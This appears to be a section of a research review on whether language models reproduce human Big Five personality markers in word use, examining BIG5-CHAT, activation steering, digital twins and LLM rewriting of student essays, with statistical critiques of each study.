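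First, they took 846,304 Facebook posts with Big Five scores and labeled the top third on each trait "high" and the bottom third "low". They then trained five "expert" models, one per trait, from a small model, Llama 3 8B. Each learned to complete a post from its first five words and a label such as "Openness high". The experts learned to write like people on Facebook, but not to hold a conversation. One output was "rusted root at the lilac festival".

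Next, the researchers needed conversations. They took 10,000 situations from SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and kept the first speaker's line.

Finally, a larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the reply with an expert's help. A language model gives every possible next token a score, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. Li and colleagues added the two models' scores:

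combined score = large model's score + 0.5 × expert's score

Suppose the large model gives "fine" and "anxious" equal probability, and the expert for high neuroticism makes "anxious" four times as likely as "fine". The combined model then makes "anxious" √4, or two, times as likely. At each step the program chose the token with the highest combined score, so it would choose "anxious" every time even if that score were only slightly higher. This procedure tends to turn small differences in word use into large ones.

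Each of the 10,000 situations has ten replies, one for each of two levels of five traits, which makes 100,000 replies in total. In one situation, a friend asks how the speaker feels after a stressful day. The speaker proposes to "review what happened" in the conscientious reply and begins the disagreeable one with "Save it, Sharif."

Two graduate students compared 200 of the new replies with replies the large model wrote from a simple persona prompt. They judged the new replies more expressive of the trait in about 50% of cases and less expressive in 10%. The figures for realism were almost the same. However, readers' impressions of realism may depend on the same stereotypes that mislead them about personality.

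### How human are the labels?

The method's value depends on the Facebook scores. Li and colleagues describe them as the writers' Big Five scores, but they may not come from questionnaires, because the dataset is from the project behind *PsychAdapter* (2024), which uses a program to estimate Big Five scores from text.

The accuracy of Li and colleagues' classifier also suggests that their trait labels were estimated rather than taken from questionnaires. It identified the trait level of individual posts 93.8% of the time. No one could do that with questionnaire scores, since even thousands of words per person predict those scores only moderately well. When the researchers trained the same type of classifier on Pennebaker and King's student essays, whose labels come from questionnaires, it was right only 50% to 60% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the essays' smaller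 number and different style, but estimated labels would be a simpler explanation.

If a program did assign the scores, the training data would exaggerate the markers from the start. When a program makes the best linear prediction of a trait from a set of words, each word's correlation with the predicted trait is

*r*(predicted) = *r*(questionnaire) / *R*

where *R* is the correlation between the prediction and the questionnaire. Text-based predictions typically have an *R* of about .38, so a marker with a human correlation of .10 would correlate .26 with the program's scores. Posts labeled "high neuroticism" would be the posts that sound neurotic, whoever wrote them.

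### Word counts in BIG5-CHAT

Li and colleagues counted words in the 100,000 replies with LIWC2015. They don't state the unit, but the figures for function words fit a rate per 10,000 words, so the table below assumes that unit and gives the other figures as percentages. The human correlations are the pooled self-report figures.

| Trait | Negative emotion, high and low | Human *r* | Positive emotion, high and low | Human *r* |
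|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 4.3 and 1.5 | .12 | 4.2 and 8.2 | −.02 |
| Extraversion | 1.4 and 2.0 | −.03 | 7.3 and 7.0 | .07 |
| Openness | 1.4 and 2.1 | .01 | 6.6 and 5.5 | −.03 |
| Agreeableness | 1.7 and 2.2 | −.10 | 8.7 and 5.8 | .10 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 and 2.1 | −.12 | 6.4 and 5.4 | .05 |

The difference in negative emotion words for neuroticism is in the right direction but far too large. The standard deviation in human texts is about 1.1 percentage points, so the gap of 2.8 points is about 2.5 human standard deviations. The human *d* is 0.24, and Han and colleagues' prompted agents had a gap of 1.5 to 1.7.

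The replies also fail the test of selectivity. Openness has no relation to negative emotion words in people, but in the replies it reduces their use almost as much as conscientiousness does. The largest gap in positive emotion words is for neuroticism, which is nearly unrelated to them in people. Extraversion is one of the traits these words do mark in people, but it has the smallest gap. As in Llama 2's stories in *PersonaLLM*, much of the variation seems to be between pleasant and unpleasant characters.

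Unlike Han and colleagues, Li and colleagues reported a baseline, the original SODA dialogues, in which 2.2% of words express negative emotion and 7.3% express positive emotion. Neurotic replies contain 2.1 percentage points more negative emotion than the baseline, while stable replies contain only 0.7 points less, so most of the gap between the two groups comes from making characters neurotic. But GPT-3.5 wrote the baseline dialogues too, so this comparison can't show whether either group's replies are close to human speech.

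The paper also lists 37 categories with the direction that earlier human studies would predict, and 27 of them differ in that direction. Some of the predictions are doubtful. One is that agreeable people use "we" less, but agreeable speakers use it more in the replies (1.8%, compared with 0.3% for disagreeable speakers), as do agreeable people in the pooled data. Another is that conscientious people use more discrepancies. The replies fit this prediction, but Pennebaker and King found the opposite in the essays they studied.

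The list has no row for "I" or for tentative words, which are two of the best tests. It also omits sentence length, which the researchers report elsewhere. Open speakers average 12.4 tokens per sentence and closed ones 10.5, a *d* of about 0.4 if the standard deviations describe the spread among replies. The difference for extraversion is only 0.4 tokens. These results support the link between openness and longer sentences found in GPT-4's stories and Han and colleagues' dialogues, but not the link with extraversion.

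### Trained models and prompted models

All those counts describe the training data. To find out what a model learns from it, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the example replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it is given the high and low replies to the same line and learns to make one more likely relative to the other.

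Li and colleagues compared the trained models with one that was only given a prompt, such as "You are a person with high neuroticism." On the Big Five Inventory, the prompted 70B model averaged 5.0 when told to be high in a trait and 1.6 when told to be low. Fine-tuning gave 5.0 and 1.3, and DPO gave 5.0 and 1.4. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement because the traits are more pronounced. For a model that should resemble ordinary people, the more extreme scores are worse, since few people give the most extreme answer to every question.

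Fine-tuning did bring the correlations among the five traits closer to the human pattern. In people, for instance, neuroticism tends to go with lower conscientiousness. The distance between the models' correlations and people's was 2.10 for prompting, 2.06 for DPO and 1.55 for fine-tuning, where 0 would be a perfect match. But these are correlations among questionnaire scores and don't involve word use.

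The closest test of language used situations the models had not seen in training. The Facebook classifier recognized the intended traits best in replies from the DPO model, while fine-tuning and prompting were about equal. A higher score means the trait is easier to detect, which could just as well indicate exaggeration as realism. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes a high-trait reply from a low-trait one, so it might widen the gap between them.

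### Training on specialist text

A model might also pick up a personality without labels, from training on a lot of one kind of text. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the original training of Llama-3-8B on different mixtures of novels, court opinions, medical papers, programming forums and other material. They used about 69 million tokens from each source and gave the 11 resulting models names such as "Legal Analyst" and "Literary Classicist". Each then answered a 1,000-item personality questionnaire.

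To explain the scores, Wang and colleagues measured five features of the training text and treated each as a stand-in for a trait. Average sentence length stood for conscientiousness, for example. Pronouns stood for low agreeableness and low extraversion, through a "detachment index":

detachment = (impersonal pronouns − personal pronouns) / total tokens

The personal pronouns are "I", "we", "you" and their other forms, while the impersonal ones include "it", "she" and "they". "I" and "we" are interchangeable in the index, although in people "I" is associated with neuroticism and "we" with extraversion and agreeableness.

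The stand-ins assume the very associations that need testing. The averages in the paper make it possible to check whether the models' questionnaire scores at least rise and fall with them:

| Feature of the training text | Assumed trait | Expected sign | Correlation across the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Conscientiousness | + | .34 |
| Detachment | Agreeableness | − | −.09 |
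| Share of commands | Extraversion | + | −.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | + | −.13 |
| Variation in emotional tone | Neuroticism | + | −.32 |

Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign. None is close to the .60 that a study of 11 models needs for significance.

Wang and colleagues explain the exceptions by combining features. They argue that the model trained on mathematics was agreeable because mathematicians write "we denote", and that the one trained on programming forums was disagreeable because "you" often introduces a correction there. These are reasonable guesses, but with 11 models and five features, a combination that fits each case is easy to find after the fact. Supporting the paper's claim of a causal link would require training texts that differ in only one feature.

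The questionnaire scores may not mean much either. Random answers from 1 to 5 would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama-3-8B averaged 3.07 to 3.33 on the five traits, with standard deviations of 1.32 to 1.44. This version was not trained to follow instructions, so it may have answered almost at random.

The researchers measured sentence length and pronouns in the training text, so their results don't show how the trained models write. A model trained on court opinions probably writes longer sentences, but that would show it had learned legal style, not conscientiousness.

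### Changing a model's internal activations

Researchers can also change a trait while the model is running, without a persona prompt or any retraining. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for extraversion, researchers can average the activations for statements by extraverts, do the same for introverts, and subtract one average from the other. They then add that direction, *v*, to the activations *h* as the model writes:

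new *h* = *h* + β × *v* / |*v*|

The number β sets the strength, and a negative value pushes toward introversion.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to compare this method with prompting and training. They measured the models' personality with a questionnaire, GPT-4o's ratings of their answers to everyday situations, and essays scored by a classifier trained on Pennebaker and King's student essays. The essay scores test whether a model's text becomes more like that of students whose questionnaires showed the same trait, although neither they nor the other two measures are word counts. The test is weak because the classifier was right about only 61% of the students.

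For extraversion, changing the activations in a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on the essays and situations. Fine-tuning and DPO did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two measures. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between questionnaires and language when they used ordinary prompts, so the gap doesn't seem limited to one method.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues came closer to measuring vocabulary in a separate set of experiments on emotions. They had Llama complete fragments such as "_ear", which could become "fear" or "tear", and choose words from a mixed list, then measured how far the words were from the target emotion. The distance was 0.50 for prompts with examples, about 0.57 for the best activation methods and 0.59 for simple prompts. Adding "slightly" or "very" to a prompt changed how emotional the model's text seemed but not which words it chose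 in these tasks.

If adverbs in a prompt don't control vocabulary, they can't reduce an exaggerated marker to the size found in human language. Changing β does vary the intensity of an emotion smoothly, so a researcher could in principle lower it until anxious and calm characters differed only as much as anxious and calm people do. Setting β too high makes the text less fluent. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.80 in all layers lowered the fluency rating from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5.

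What the direction represents also matters. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) derived directions from questionnaire items and found that these directions also separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. A direction that captures the meaning of "anxious" might make a model write about anxiety more often without making it use pronouns the way an anxious person does. Counting "I" at several values of β, with the topic fixed, would test this.

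### Does training bring markers closer to human size?

The studies above don't answer this directly. Li and colleagues compared trained and prompted models by questionnaire and classifier, not by word rates. Their training data contain a larger gap in negative emotion words than Han and colleagues' prompts produced, so a model that accurately reproduced the data would exaggerate at least that marker more than the prompted models did.

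*PsychAdapter* has a design better suited to the question. It adds five numbers to a language model's input, one for each trait, instead of describing the character in words. To generate text for an extravert, the researchers set the other four traits to their averages and extraversion to

average + *k* × standard deviation

where *k* can be anything from −3 to 3. This solves two problems with persona prompts. The researcher knows exactly how extreme the character is, and the other traits don't change unless someone changes them.

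For characters one standard deviation above and below average in neuroticism, a human correlation of .10 predicts a gap of 0.2 human standard deviations in the use of "I". But *PsychAdapter* also learned from scores that a program estimated from text. With an *R* of .38, the predicted gap rises to about 0.5 (0.2 divided by .38), even if the model reproduces its training data perfectly. To match the human gap, researchers would have to multiply *k* by .38 or train on text from people who had filled in a questionnaire.

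## Do a person's own markers survive when a model imitates or rewrites their text?

Nobody knows how an invented character would really write, but researchers can compare a model's version of a real person's writing with that person's own text and trait scores. If anxious people use "I" more than calm people do, the difference should remain in the model's versions of their texts.

To test whether a person's markers survive, researchers have given models half of the person's essay, the person's survey answers, or a complete text to rewrite.

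### Continuing a person's essay

Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, used more than 2,000 of the student essays from Pennebaker and King's project. They gave the first half of each essay to two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (8 billion parameters each), and asked for 24 more sentences in the same style and tone. A second version of the prompt added the student's Big Five profile, with a label for each trait, and told the model to reflect it.

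The profile made the continuations share more word sequences with what the student wrote next. Measured against a human baseline, Llama's score for shared sequences rose from a *d* of −0.60 to 0.15, and DeepSeek's from −0.32 to −0.14. But similarity in meaning fell slightly for both models.

This doesn't show that either model used the profile to imitate the student. Llama's continuations were erratic without the profile, so the longer prompt may have helped only by keeping the model on task. Giving the models another student's profile would have tested this, much as Yeh and colleagues swapped speakers' LIWC scores.

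Dzhubaeva and colleagues measured personality with a classifier that scored each text on the five traits, rather than by counting word categories. DeepSeek's model writes a draft, reasons about the task and then writes a final version, so the table gives the scores for the final version.

| Text | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
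| Students' essays | .43 | .36 | .80 | .37 | .49 |
| Llama, no profile | .89 | .40 | .30 | .34 | .30 |
| Llama, with profile | .90 | .34 | .33 | .35 | .27 |
| DeepSeek, no profile | .33 | .32 | .96 | .25 | .20 |
| DeepSeek, with profile | .32 | .33 | .96 | .25 | .18 |

The profile changed none of these averages by more than .06, though they should have moved close to the students' averages if the models had followed the profiles perfectly. Both models seem to have kept their own default style.

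Averages can't show whether individual differences survived. Even if Llama made everyone sound outgoing, an extraverted student's continuation might still have scored higher on extraversion than an introverted student's. The researchers would have to correlate each student's questionnaire score with the score of that student's continuation.

The classifier's accuracy is also doubtful. It gave the students an average of .80 for agreeableness and .36 for neuroticism, although the labels in this corpus split the students roughly in half on both traits. In every set of model texts, either extraversion or agreeableness scored about .9 or higher while the other scored about .3. With the profile, the scores for DeepSeek's model reversed, from .96 for extraversion and .31 for agreeableness in its first versions to .32 and .96 in its final versions. The scores may reflect some general feature of the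 text rather than two separate traits.

Of the main markers, the researchers measured only sentence length directly. Adding the profile lengthened Llama's average sentence from 19.1 to 23.3 words and shortened DeepSeek's from 16.3 to 15.6. Because the profiles included high and low scorers on every trait, these changes probably reflect the longer prompt rather than personality. The students' own average fell from 20.1 words in the first halves of their essays to 13.8 in the second halves, so sentence length is a poor basis for comparing people with models.

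### Imitating a person from survey answers

A "digital twin" is a model that answers as a particular person after reading information about them. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) compared free writing by digital twins with free writing by the real people, in English and Chinese. They used the models Gemma-4-31B-it, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

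The English texts were Americans' memories of the Covid-19 pandemic. One set of twins received only demographic information, such as age and sex, and the other also received the person's answers to a long set of questionnaires. For the Chinese texts, 42 students watched an unreleased documentary and wrote about it, while the models read its script.

Zhang and Ma measured sentence length, vocabulary, names, pairs of word types, and how close each text was in meaning to themes such as nostalgia and threat. They did not count LIWC categories, so their results don't directly cover "I", negative emotion words or hedges.

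| Feature | Twins compared with people | Effect of a fuller profile |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and similar details | Fewer in every model, in both languages | Still fewer than in human text |
| Variety of vocabulary | Greater in nearly every condition | The difference remained |
| Number and length of sentences | Varied less from text to text | The difference remained |
| Pairs of word types | More pairs built around verbs in English, more adverbs in Chinese | Closer to people in one of four models in English, but in all four in Chinese |
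| Closeness to themes | Different from people in English | Closer to people in all four models in English; mixed results in Chinese |

A fuller profile improved the content of the English twins' writing more than its style. This fits the earlier finding that prompts change questionnaire answers more than word use. In another part of the same research, fuller profiles also gave the best predictions of people's answers to Big Five questions.

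In English, people used more pairs of a pronoun and a verb, such as "I went" or "I was", than the twins did. The twins may therefore have used "I" less, but the measure doesn't distinguish "I went" from "they went".

Some of the differences have little to do with style. A person remembering the pandemic can name a sister or a town, but a model given only questionnaire answers doesn't have those names. The researchers also instructed the twins to match the average length of the human texts, which alone would make the number of sentences more uniform.

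The improvements may not come from personality either. For the documentary, the fuller profile included answers the students gave after watching it, so the twins could have done better because they had information about what each student noticed. The study had only 42 students, so finding no significant difference between them and Gemma's twins on any theme is weak evidence that they matched.

These comparisons, like the averages for the essay continuations, don't show whether each twin resembled its own person more than it resembled anyone else. The twins could match people's overall pronoun use even if calm participants' twins used pronouns as often as anxious participants do. With Big Five scores for the same people, researchers could test this by correlating people's neuroticism with their twins' use of "I" and comparing the result with the correlation in the people's own text.

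### Rewriting a person's text

In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had three models rewrite each of 2,348 student essays. The researchers asked only for a rephrasing in one prompt, and for the best syntax and grammar and any other necessary revisions in the other. They then correlated word use in the original and rewritten essays with the students' own questionnaire scores.

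*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly the same correlations, so the two papers are one body of evidence. The table shows some of the results, with a range across the three models for the grammar prompt.

| Trait and words | Original | Rephrased by Gemini Pro | Rephrased by GPT-3.5 | Rephrased by Llama | Grammar prompt |
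|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, "I" | −.13 | −.07 | −.11 | −.07 | −.14 to −.09 |
| Openness, long words | .09 | .04 | .00 | .04 | −.01 to .07 |
| Neuroticism, "I" | .15 | −.02 | .16 | .15 | .12 to .15 |
| Neuroticism, negative emotion | .19 | .18 | .20 | .21 | .15 to .21 |
| Extraversion, positive emotion | .10 | .09 | .12 | .10 | .05 to .11 |
| Agreeableness, swear words | −.12 | −.03 | −.06 | −.03 | −.08 |
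| Conscientiousness, anger words | −.12 | −.12 | −.11 | −.04 | −.12 to −.06 |

Emotion words survived best. A model that keeps the meaning of "I'm worried about the exam" has to keep "worried" or replace it with a similar word, which is probably on the same LIWC list. Long words and swear words depend more on style than on meaning. Models tend to use long words whoever the writer is, and GPT-3.5's rephrasing cut swearing by about 80%, leaving too little to distinguish agreeable writers from disagreeable ones.

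The correlation between neuroticism and "I" survived in five of the six sets of rewrites but vanished when Gemini rephrased the essays. Gemini's rewrites of the essays also varied most in how closely they kept the original meaning. Gemini may have summarized some essays or retold them in the third person, but that is a guess.

**Hedges** are harder to assess because neither paper reports how tentative words relate to personality. The closest evidence is on empathy. People who reported more concern for others used fewer tentative words in essays about news stories (a correlation of −.13). The correlation was between −.09 and −.17 in every set of rewrites except Llama's rephrasings, where it was −.02. But only 57 people wrote the 711 essays, so these figures are less precise than they would be with 711 different writers.

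### How large are the changes?

Sourati and colleagues mostly describe a marker as lost if its correlation was significant before rewriting but not afterwards. This can make a tiny change look important. For example, they count the link between extraversion and pronouns as lost, although the correlation fell only from .064 to .055.

It is better to test the change itself. For small correlations in the same group of people, the standard error of the difference is about

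√(2(1 − *c*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of writers and *c* is the correlation between their word rates before and after rewriting. The papers don't report *c*. If it is .7, the standard error for 2,348 writers is .016, and a change has to be larger than about .03 to be significant. The fall from −.13 to −.07 for openness and "I" would then be real, but GPT-3.5's fall from −.13 to −.11 could be chance.

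The same quantity helps explain why markers weaken. If a model changes people's word rates in ways unrelated to their traits, then

*r*(rewritten) = *c* × *r*(original)

A fall from −.13 to −.07 implies that *c* is about .54, so people who used "I" often in the original would tend to use it often in the rewritten version, but not always.

Llama's rephrasing nearly halved the correlation between openness and "I" but left the one between neuroticism and "I" at .15. Random changes should have weakened both by the same proportion, because both correlations use the same counts of "I" from the same essays. Chance may account for part of the discrepancy, but Llama could also have removed some uses of "I" more often than others.

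An example in *Secret Keepers* shows how that could happen. A student blames ten days of rain for people's moods, writing "I guess that has a lot to do with everyone's attitudes." In the rephrased version, the rain "seems to be affecting everyone's attitudes", which keeps a hedge but drops the "I". The student's tiredness is still described in the first person ("I am also tired"). Over the whole extract, first-person singular words fall from 7 out of 59 (12%) to 4 out of 42 (10%).

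If neurotic writers use "I" mainly to describe their feelings, rephrasing may preserve most of those uses. Less open writers' extra uses of "I" may come more from phrases like "I guess", which a model can easily replace. The grammar prompt changed "I guess" to "I believe", keeping the "I", which is consistent with the finding that the link between openness and "I" survived better under that prompt. One example can't establish the pattern, but researchers could test it by counting which verbs follow "I" before and after rewriting.

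### Inferring personality from edited text

Researchers studying many people need larger samples when markers are weaker. Detecting a correlation of −.13 with 80% probability requires about 460 people, while detecting one of −.07 requires about 1,600. A single marker is nearly useless for judging one person even in their original text, so weakening it makes little difference there.

Programs that combine many words can lose more predictive power to rewriting than single words can. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on the original essays to label writers high or low on each trait, then applied them to the rewritten versions. The classifiers' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from .658 to .602. Random guessing would score .514, so rewriting removed 39% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing.

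| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .673 | .615 | .516 | 37% |
| Conscientiousness | .647 | .593 | .511 | 40% |
| Extraversion | .663 | .602 | .516 | 41% |
| Agreeableness | .685 | .640 | .531 | 29% |
| Neuroticism | .618 | .556 | .501 | 53% |

Neuroticism lost the most, even though its best-known markers mostly survived. The classifiers must have relied partly on other features of the essays.

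These percentages probably overstate the effect of rewriting. The researchers kept only the classifier runs that beat guessing on the original essays. This favors runs that did well on those essays partly by chance, and some of their advantage would have disappeared on any new set of texts. *Secret Keepers* calls the fall slight and stresses that significant declines were infrequent among individual classifiers, while the later paper describes the same fall but emphasizes the erosion of people's distinctive language.

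Rewriting also biased the classifiers' answers. When it changed a correct label, it tended to make the writer look more open (*d* = 0.21), more agreeable (0.27) and especially less extraverted (0.52). An employer who screened cover letters with such a classifier could therefore mistake applicants for introverts because they had polished their letters with a model. Collecting more letters wouldn't fix this, because the errors tend in the same direction.

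The direction of the bias may depend on the classifier. The classifier Dzhubaeva and colleagues used rated models' continuations as much less open than the students' essays, whereas these classifiers rated rewritten essays as more open. The tasks and models also differed, but the disagreement is a reason not to use a bias found with one classifier to correct results from another.

Rewriting could also bias studies of personality if people who use models differ in personality from people who don't. GPT-3.5's rephrasing lowered pronoun use in the essays by about a third of a standard deviation. If open people were more likely to use models, their published texts would contain fewer pronouns partly because of the rephrasing. A researcher who didn't know this would overestimate the link between openness and low pronoun use in people's own writing.

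Text from before late 2022 is much safer for studying a person's own markers. Sourati and colleagues examined 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts, dating from 2018 onward. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the complexity of the writing became more uniform in all three collections. The share of texts that a detector identified as AI-written helped predict the change in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. This is a correlation over time, and the abstracts were already growing more uniform before ChatGPT, but it suggests that AI-edited text is now common enough to affect large collections.

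Researchers who collect new text can ask people to write without a model, or at least ask whether they used one. They could also train classifiers on rewritten essays, which might remove the bias but could not recover differences that the rewriting erased. Longer samples may also help. In *Secret Keepers*, rewriting damaged predictions of empathy less often when the researchers combined all of a person's essays.

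### Do newer models weaken markers more?

The two papers by Sourati and colleagues can't answer this, even though the second is a year newer. Both used GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. The first names Llama 2 as the third model and the second names Llama 3, but the Llama correlations for personality are essentially identical in the two papers. Two different models would be unlikely to produce the same figures for so many markers, so one of the papers probably names the wrong Llama model.

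The newer models in Zhang and Ma's study still wrote more uniformly than people did, but they were not given a person's text to preserve. When rewriting a text, a newer model might keep more of the writer's voice because it follows instructions more closely, or less of it because it makes larger changes.

The prompt may matter as much as the model. When GPT-3.5 only rephrased the student essays, the variation in their complexity hardly changed, but it fell by 29% when the prompt asked for a polished academic style. A fair comparison of old and new models would therefore use the same essays and the same prompts, including one that asks the model to keep the writer's voice. It should report *c* for each marker as well as the correlations with personality, because *c* directly measures whether the people who said "I" most in their own essays still say it most in the rewritten ones.
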